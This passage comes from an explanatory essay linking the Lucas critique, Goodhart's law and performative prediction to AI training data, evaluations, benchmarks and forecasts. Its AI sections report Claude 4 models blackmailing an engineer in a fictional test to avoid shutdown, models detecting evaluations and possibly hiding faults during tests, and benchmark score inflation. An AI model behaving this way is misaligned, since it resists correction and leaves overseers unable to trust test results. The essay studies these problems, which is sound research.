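Lucas thought the last row was the more realistic case, though 4.5 was probably somewhat too high because firms in his model can adjust fully within a year. The ratio compares years with and without the credit, so it does not measure how much investment the policy adds overall. In the last row, firms' average yearly cost is about $28.50, only slightly less than the $29 they would pay if there were never a credit. Most of the extra demand in credit years is therefore shifted from other years. But the policy was meant to shift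 investment into recessions, and the standard method had greatly underestimated the credit's effect on that timing.

### Keep the model secret

Suppose the economist who estimated the effect of a permanent credit never shows anyone the model. For unrelated reasons, the legislature replaces the permanent credit with one that comes and goes. Firms respond to the new law, and the model's estimate is too low by a factor of 4.5, just as it would have been if every firm had read the model.

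Unlike performativity, the Lucas critique does not depend on publication. The navigation service's forecast of 0.8 was right while it was secret, and publishing it caused the error. In Lucas's case secrecy makes no difference, because the model has not affected what it describes. If the economist publishes the model and the tax rule stays the same, Lucas's argument gives no reason to expect the parameters to change.

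The two effects can occur together. If the legislature adopts the new credit because of the model, the model has changed the economy. If that change makes the model less accurate, the case is also counterperformative. But the estimate would have been just as wrong if the legislature had adopted the credit for reasons unrelated to the model.

Keeping the policy rule secret would make people's responses harder to predict. Economists can predict these responses only if they and the public have a similar view of the policy, so Lucas wanted governments to announce their rules. If policy follows no discernible pattern, people learn about it slowly and θ moves unpredictably. Lucas used rational expectations to work out θ(λ), but Goutsmedt and colleagues point out that the critique requires only that expectations respond to policy in some way. Soros could accept this even though he rejects rational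 expectations.

### Did the parameters move?

Many of Lucas's opponents accepted his logic but doubted that the effect was large. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, by Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, describes how the Keynesian economists whose models he had criticized tested for it. Alan Blinder fitted equations that predict American inflation from its own past values, which stand in for people's expectations. If a more inflationary policy had changed how people formed expectations, the coefficients should have shifted, but Blinder found no statistically significant shift in data from 1955 to 1987.

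Olivier Blanchard studied the effects of the Federal Reserve's policy change in October 1979, when under Paul Volcker it tightened monetary policy and began to target the money supply. The Phillips curve in a leading commercial model barely changed, at least until 1982. But the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates appeared to shift, as Lucas would have expected.

Bennett McCallum replied that people adjust to a new policy only if they believe in it, and they may not have believed the Federal Reserve. This is plausible, but it makes the critique harder to refute, since its defenders can explain any stable parameter by saying that people were sceptical. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, reviewed the journal articles that cited Lucas's paper and found "virtually no evidence" for the critique.

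Rudebusch's *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (2002) offers a way to reconcile this with Lucas. He simulated an economy in which people look ahead and the central bank's rule changes by about as much as the Federal Reserve's had, so the critique holds by construction. When he fitted a model without explicit expectations to the simulated data, its parameters shifted, but usually too little for stability tests to detect.

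The tests may also miss real shifts. Surico and Lubik (2006), in *The Empirical Relevance of the Lucas Critique*, argue that a new policy rule changes the size of an equation's random errors as well as its coefficients, which makes popular stability tests much less likely to detect a shift. Once they allowed for this, they found the critique relevant in both simulated and actual data.

Either way, past stability is only limited reassurance. If the Federal Reserve's changes were too small to move the parameters much, a bigger change might still move them. In the tax example, the error is large.

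A related dispute is over why Keynesian models failed to predict that inflation and unemployment would rise together in the 1970s. Lucas and Thomas Sargent called this an "econometric failure on a grand scale". The Keynesians blamed oil and food prices. Otto Eckstein simulated seven kinds of shock, including changes in monetary and fiscal policy, in a large model, and only the energy crisis produced both high inflation and high unemployment. In a 1982 letter to Stanley Fischer, Lucas separated the question of whether shifting parameters make a model unreliable for comparing policies from the question of whether they caused the forecast errors of the 1970s. Eckstein's result bears mainly on the second question. With oil prices added, a model could forecast the 1970s perfectly and still be wrong about the effects of a new policy rule.

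### Does Lucas's own method survive?

Lucas and Sargent proposed estimating features of people's behaviour that do not depend on policy, then simulating how the same people would behave under each policy rule. Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon (1984), in a note with the same title as Lucas's paper, *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, used his argument against this method. Each simulation assumes that people treat the simulated rule as permanent, but if governments sometimes change their rules, rational people will expect further changes and allow for them.

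Grossman (1984), in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, illustrates the difficulty using enrolment in engineering courses. Fewer students enrol when studying becomes more expensive, but more enrol if they expect the cost to rise later. Suppose $1,000 of extra cost now deters 30 students, while $1,000 of extra expected cost next year brings in 20. If the cost had always been $1,000 higher, enrolment would have been 10 lower. But if the government raises it by $1,000 today and students expect half the increase to last, enrolment falls by 30 − 10 = 20. Lucas and Sargent's method gives the first answer, which describes a different history, but a government considering a change needs the second.

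Sargent conceded that the method contains an "internal contradiction" but defended using it. A model that also predicts which rule the government will choose leaves the government with no choice to make, so there is no point in advising it. This practical defence does not remove the contradiction. It is most convincing when people expect a change to last, because the two answers are then nearly the same.

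Some decisions may not need such a method. A central bank deciding whether to raise interest rates by a quarter of a point has usually made many similar decisions before. Kocherlakota's *Practical Policy Evaluation* shows that, under fairly weak conditions, regressions on past data can identify the best choice in such a case.

### Goodhart's joke

Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, arrived at a similar idea from experience. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart 1984), a reprint of the 1975 paper behind the law, concerns Britain's troubles after it changed its system of monetary management in 1971. In the early 1970s, central banks were starting to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. There are several measures of money, which include different bank deposits, and each country tended to pick the one with the most stable past relation to national income. By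 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets.

At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart proposed "Goodhart's law", that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In his later encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law*, he calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" that, unlike the Lucas critique, rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The entry, which a blog reposted in 2018, is probably from the first edition of the *Elgar Encyclopedia of Central Banking*, since the second edition includes his *Goodhart's law* (2025).

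In the same entry, Goodhart writes that his law contains the core of the Lucas critique, because people change their behaviour when the method of control changes. He considers the law more general because it also covers the authorities. Officials who set a target want to show that they have met it, so they may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation by the people they regulate.

The overlap is smaller than Goodhart suggests. He describes people who adjust their behaviour to meet a target, but the firms in Lucas's example have no target and only buy machines when machines are cheap. The tax credit is also not a proxy, which is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal.

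The best-known version of the law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, objects that this turns a point about statistical regularities into a complaint about targets in general. A thermostat both measures and targets the temperature, and the temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat is meant to control. The number of smallpox infections is a good target for a campaign to eliminate smallpox. Davies thinks Goodhart's lesson is to target the thing one cares about, as central banks now do when they target inflation itself.

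The social scientist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, distinguishes this concern with gaming from Goodhart's concern with inferences that fail when the rules change.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant identify four ways that pursuing a proxy can weaken its relation to the goal. They acknowledge that these do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. Two of the four involve no feedback.

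The first is *regressional*. Suppose that an employer tests job applicants and

score = quality + error

where quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance. What quality should the employer expect from an applicant who scores 3? Quality and error have the same distribution, so neither is likely to have contributed more than the other. Each has an expected value of 1.5. The baker's formula gives the same answer, since w is one half when the two variances are equal. If the applicant took another test with a fresh error, the expected score would be 1.5.

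The employer has picked a high score, and high scores tend to include good luck, even though nobody has cheated, studied for the test or reacted to it. If quality and error each have a variance of 1, the correlation between score and quality is about 0.71 among all applicants, but only about 0.31 among the 1.7 per cent who score above 3. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this effect is unavoidable with any inexact proxy. It is fairly harmless if the employer knows the variances, because halving every score then gives the expected quality, and the applicant with the highest score still has the highest expected quality.

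Some of what Goodhart saw may have been regression to the mean. Central banks chose the measures of money with the best past record, and part of that record was probably luck. Chance alone could therefore explain why the chosen measures deteriorated most, but not why they became worse guides than the rejected ones, if that happened.

In the *extremal* variant, the proxy takes values outside the range in which people studied it. Suppose that d units of fertiliser raise a field's yield by 10d − d². Below one unit this is close to a straight line, so someone who has studied only that range might expect more fertiliser always to mean a higher yield. A buyer who therefore picks the most heavily fertilised field on the market, with 10 units, gets no extra yield. The relation between fertiliser and yield did not change, and the buyer's choice did not affect any field.

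The *causal* variant requires an intervention. Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, imagines a government that sees births follow sales of wedding rings and restricts those sales to slow population growth, but couples marry and have children without rings. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind. This is feedback, since acting on the model changes the wind it describes, and it is also counterperformative, but it does not depend on anyone's beliefs or incentives. In the simplest causal case, a teacher who wants students to learn just raises their grades, which breaks the link between grades and learning without any response from the students.

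The *adversarial* variant involves other people with goals of their own. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. In Manheim's milder example, a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more and starts grading students on how many they ask. Students then ask questions that get in the way of learning. This variant is feedback through people's reactions and is the closest to Campbell's concern.

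Adversarial failures can also work through selection. If a school knows that inspectors will judge it by its average score, it can enter only its strongest pupils for the test. The average then becomes a worse guide to the school, even though no pupil has learned more or less. This is still feedback, because the school chooses which pupils to enter based on how the inspectors will judge it.

Manheim suggests preventing gaming by keeping a metric secret or choosing it afterwards, though secrecy can make people trust the system less. A school that does not know which results count cannot easily select pupils to improve them. Secrecy does not fix problems that arise without gaming. The windmills would slow the wind even if nobody knew about the model, and an applicant who scored 3 on a secret test would still have an expected quality of 1.5.

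## AI models, benchmarks and forecasts that alter their own targets

Most machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whatever the model predicts. A bank that uses a model to predict loan defaults can break this assumption by charging higher interest to applicants rated as risky, which makes them more likely to default. Other applicants may change their payment habits to get a better rating. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes both effects. It treats the gaming as a case of Goodhart's law but does not equate performative prediction with that law, since a navigation service can change traffic without any driver trying to manipulate the service.

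### Learning and steering

In performative prediction, θ stands for the parameters of the model that somebody deploys, and the *distribution map* D(θ) gives the data that follow. (In Lucas's notation θ described the economy. Here the deployed model plays the part of his policy rule λ.) Write Risk(θ, D) for the average error of model θ on data D. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data it has produced:

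Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ)) for every other model θ′

It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better on the data which that other model would itself produce:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ′)) for every other model θ′

Risk(θ, D(θ)) is the model's *performative risk*. A stable model is a fixed point of retraining, so a firm that keeps retraining on its latest data will end at one if it settles anywhere. The firm can check stability using only the data it already has. To check optimality, it would need to know what would have happened under models it never deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore compare stable models to echo chambers.

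They also split the performative risk of a new model θ, which replaces an old model φ, into two parts:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

A firm can lower the first part by *learning*, which means fitting the existing data better, and the part in brackets by *steering*, which means changing the data to suit the model. A video service may learn that a viewer likes cooking programmes, or it may recommend so many of them that the viewer watches little else. Its error falls either way, so better predictions after deployment do not prove that the service understands its viewers better. To separate the two effects, the service can have the new model make predictions while the old one still chooses the recommendations.

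A well-calibrated forecaster may still be doing badly. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time, and likewise for other percentages. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who randomises can always find predictions that are very nearly calibrated, even if people's response to them is discontinuous. The 1954 result did not cover discontinuous responses. In the beach example, everyone stays away if the forecast says the beach will be at least half full. A forecaster can toss a coin each morning to choose between "half full" and "just under half full". The beach is then empty on about half the days and packed on the rest, so the forecasts are right on average, but each one is wrong by about half the beach's capacity.

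Perdomo also shows that such a predictor can have the worst possible performative risk. The example can be restated for a school where a pupil's chance of graduating is whatever the school predicts, moved one percentage point towards 50 per cent. If the school tosses a coin to choose between predicting 50 per cent and slightly more, its predictions are almost perfectly calibrated. But their average squared error is 0.25, the highest possible here, because they don't help identify who will graduate. If the school instead predicts that nobody will graduate, 1 per cent do, and the error is only 0.01. The error is the same if it predicts that everybody will graduate, because 99 per cent then do.

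Accuracy is no basis for choosing between those two predictions, although one of them harms nearly every pupil. Some American school districts predict who will graduate so that they can help pupils at risk, and they want their warnings to turn out wrong. Retraining such a model until its predictions come true would not serve that aim, so the district should judge the model by how many pupils graduate.

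### Does writing about bad AI make AI bad?

Large language models learn from text that includes science fiction and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. A model may learn from this text how an AI behaves and then act that way, which would make the text a self-fulfilling prophecy. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards. One model learned from ordinary web text, and one from the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the data and showed AIs in high-stakes situations, misbehaving in one model's documents and behaving well in the other's.

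The researchers then gave each model short scenarios and asked it to choose between a good action and a bad one. They had written synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the scenarios but not the other 1,503. The table gives the share of bad choices.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
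| Ordinary, plus misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The stories of good behaviour had a large effect that carried over to the other questions, while the stories of bad behaviour had a small effect that did not. After further training to make the models into helpful assistants, the model that had read about misbehaving AIs even chose the bad action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. The experiment therefore gives much stronger evidence of a self-fulfilling prophecy for good behaviour than for bad. Removing AI discussion reduced bad choices on both sets of questions, but the filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion, so the unfavourable discussion may not have caused those choices.

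OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, used the same documents on a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini. On the multiple-choice scenarios, the results followed the expected order, but with smaller gaps. The differences mostly vanished once the researchers trained the models to reason and tested them in realistic conversations and on agentic tasks. In the conversations, models trained on documents about misbehaving AIs usually did as well as those trained on documents about well-behaved ones, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither. This may be because any text on the subject makes such failures easier for a model to recognise, and so easier to train away.

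Anthropic's experience looks more favourable to the idea that writing about dangerous AI helps to produce it, though it does not prove it. The company's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues report that they cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent by training a model on stories of admirable AIs and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. This shows that good text helps, but not that bad text caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work whatever the cause. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the behaviour mainly to gaps in safety training, which left the model to fall back on what it had learned from text.

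Text also seems to influence a model less than examples of what to do. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who assign crews to trading voyages according to a fair-minded charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 sample decisions in which the charter favoured the cheapest crew. When the charter and the cheapest option later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Changing 164 of the samples to favour the cheapest crew over the charter's choice cut this to 13 per cent. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as readily as before.

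If text about AI does change AI, it can do so without anyone believing the text or planning the change, because the developer only has to include the text in the training data. This kind of performativity is unusual because the system learns from descriptions of systems like itself, whereas in a bank run people react to a rumour about the bank. As a remedy, asking people to stop writing about dangerous AI would remove warnings that human readers need, and the evidence suggests it would help less than adding good examples and training on the right decisions.

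### When a model recognises a test

Developers who test models before release assume that the models will behave the same way afterwards. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six models with published weights and found internal activity in each that distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. A second model, acting as judge, found no mention of being tested in at least 94 per cent of their answers, so a model's silence about being tested is weak evidence that it has not noticed.

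Testing an AI model can raise a problem that resembles the Lucas critique. Developers test the model under one regime, in which they are watching and may retrain it, and deploy it under another. If the model acts on what it expects to happen in each regime, the test results are a poor guide to its behaviour in deployment, however carefully the developers measured them.

But a model may also behave differently in tests because it has learned one habit for tidy exam problems and another for rambling requests, with no expectations about the consequences of either. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this fragility from strategic dependence, in which the model pursues different objectives in different settings, and notes that the two look identical within the test. Only strategic dependence is a Lucas-type failure. An experimenter could look for it by keeping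 the wording fixed and changing the consequences of the answer, such as whether the developers will use it for retraining. Changing only the wording would reveal fragility.

Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, argue that models may misbehave in these experiments because they pick up what safety researchers hope to find. ("Performative" here has its theatrical sense.) They found that models often took a conversation for a test even after reading that it was real, and more often when the text was in a researcher's style. This shows that models are sensitive to style, but not why they then behave as they do. If Baek and colleagues are right, the tests overstate how badly models behave elsewhere, whereas a model that hides its faults during tests would make them understate it.

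More varied questions would help with fragility. Developers also need tests that the model cannot tell from deployment, or evidence from deployment itself, to deal with strategic behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute has compared its test scenarios with records of its own staff using a coding agent. Its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) concedes that some suspicion of being tested may be unavoidable, because many of the dangers the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform.

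### Three reasons for a higher score

Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, raise a different problem. A score can rise without the model getting better. One reason is luck. Chatbot Arena ranks models by showing people two anonymous answers and asking them to vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. A company that does this can choose to publish only the best result. If all 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and collecting new votes on the winning version corrects it.

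Fresh votes would not help if the developer had trained the model to do well on the test. Singh and colleagues found that increasing the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70 per cent raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Such a gain is repeatable, but it may not extend to other tasks.

Kutasov and colleagues had the same trouble with their blackmail test. They trained a model on thousands of similar dilemmas, in which it explained why it was refusing to misbehave, and its rate of misbehaviour on the test fell from 22 to about 3 per cent. But this training did not reduce misbehaviour on broader audits held out of training. They then tried conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. With 3 million tokens of these, the model did as well on the test as one trained on about 85 million tokens of test-like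 dilemmas, and it did better on a broader assessment. Because the two models had nearly the same score on the blackmail test, only a test unlike the training data could show that they had learned different things.

The third reason is that the model has become more capable. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test set in a series of unfamiliar environments. People could solve all of them, while leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. Suppose that a later model scores 70 per cent with the standard test set-up and 95 per cent with one adapted to the model, and that a rival scores 80 per cent with the standard set-up. The adapted set-up adds 25 points, enough to put the first model ahead of its rival. But neither the set-up nor luck could explain a rise from under 1 per cent to 70, so most of that rise would have to reflect something the models had learned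 to do. Testing them in new environments of a different design could show how much of what they learned is specific to puzzles of this type.

A benchmark can also be performative if publishing it changes what researchers work on. The effect on the accuracy of claims based on the benchmark depends on the claim. If a low score is read as "AI cannot do this", that claim may become false because the score attracts researchers to the problem. The claim that the score measures general reasoning may become more accurate if the methods they invent work elsewhere, and less accurate if those methods work only on the benchmark.

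A rising score alone does not show that a benchmark directed research, because researchers might have made the same progress without it. To check, the benchmark's designers could create two equally hard tests for each of several skills, publish one test for some skills and keep both tests secret for the rest. If scores on the secret tests rose faster for the skills with a published test, publication had probably directed research towards those skills. If scores on a published test rose much faster than scores on the secret test of the same skill, developers had probably trained their models towards the published test.

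### Forecasts that investors and models can read

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and build increasingly capable successors. The leading laboratory slows down in one ending and races ahead in the other.

How to judge an AI forecast depends partly on whether it assumes that nobody will slow AI down. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 60 per cent chance of reaching some level by a certain date if nobody slows it down, and 10 per cent if somebody does. If the chance of a slowdown is 10 per cent, the overall chance is 55 per cent. If the forecast then alarms governments and raises the chance of a slowdown to 40 per cent, the overall chance falls to 40 per cent. The conditional forecast of 60 per cent is still as accurate as before, and would not be refuted just because AI failed to reach that level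 by the date. A forecast could also spur laboratories to race each other, which would change the conditional probability itself.

Showing that people use a forecast is much easier than showing that it alters the outcome. Tice and colleagues took a passage from *AI 2027* in which an AI considers how to make its successor loyal to itself, and turned it into one of their test questions. In MacKenzie's terms, this use is generic performativity. A published scenario can also end up in the training data of the systems it is about. But the same researchers found that stories of misbehaving AIs had little or no effect outside closely matching questions, so there is little reason to think that *AI 2027* makes its own plot more likely in this way.

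Showing effective performativity would require evidence that the forecast changed a decision, such as dated records in which a company or government changed its plans after reading the forecast and gave it as a reason. The stated reason could be a pretext, so a stronger test would be to brief some randomly chosen officials or investors on the forecast and compare their later decisions with those of the rest. Showing that the forecast changed the arrival date would also require an estimate of how much those decisions sped up or delayed the research.

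Investment can raise AI's abilities without any published forecast. If investors value a laboratory at $100 billion, it can raise $10 billion by selling a tenth of itself. If higher expectations lift the valuation to $300 billion, the same tenth brings in $30 billion, which pays for three times as much computing power. Better models may follow and seem to confirm the higher valuation. This is Soros's reflexivity working through the share price. The conglomerates' takeovers raised earnings per share without improving any business, whereas the laboratory's added computing power can make its models more capable.

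The investors may still lose their money, because a high valuation depends on profits as well as on what the models can do, and competition could force laboratories to sell very capable models cheaply. A forecast about what AI can do might then come true partly because of a bubble that later burst.

Simulations can help to explore such loops, but some of their results follow directly from their assumptions. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates AI companies, journalists, consumers, funders and a regulator. Favourable coverage draws consumers to a company and bad coverage drives them away. However, the total capital available to funders grows at a preset 7 per cent a month, regardless of anyone's expectations.

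Events such as a stock-market fall that starts in another industry could provide evidence of whether expectations help drive AI progress, because they change how much money laboratories can raise but have little to do with what their models can do. If the laboratories that lost the most funding then bought less computing power and their models improved more slowly, expectations were probably helping to drive progress. A rise in investment after an optimistic forecast would be much weaker evidence, since investors and forecasters often react to the same new models.
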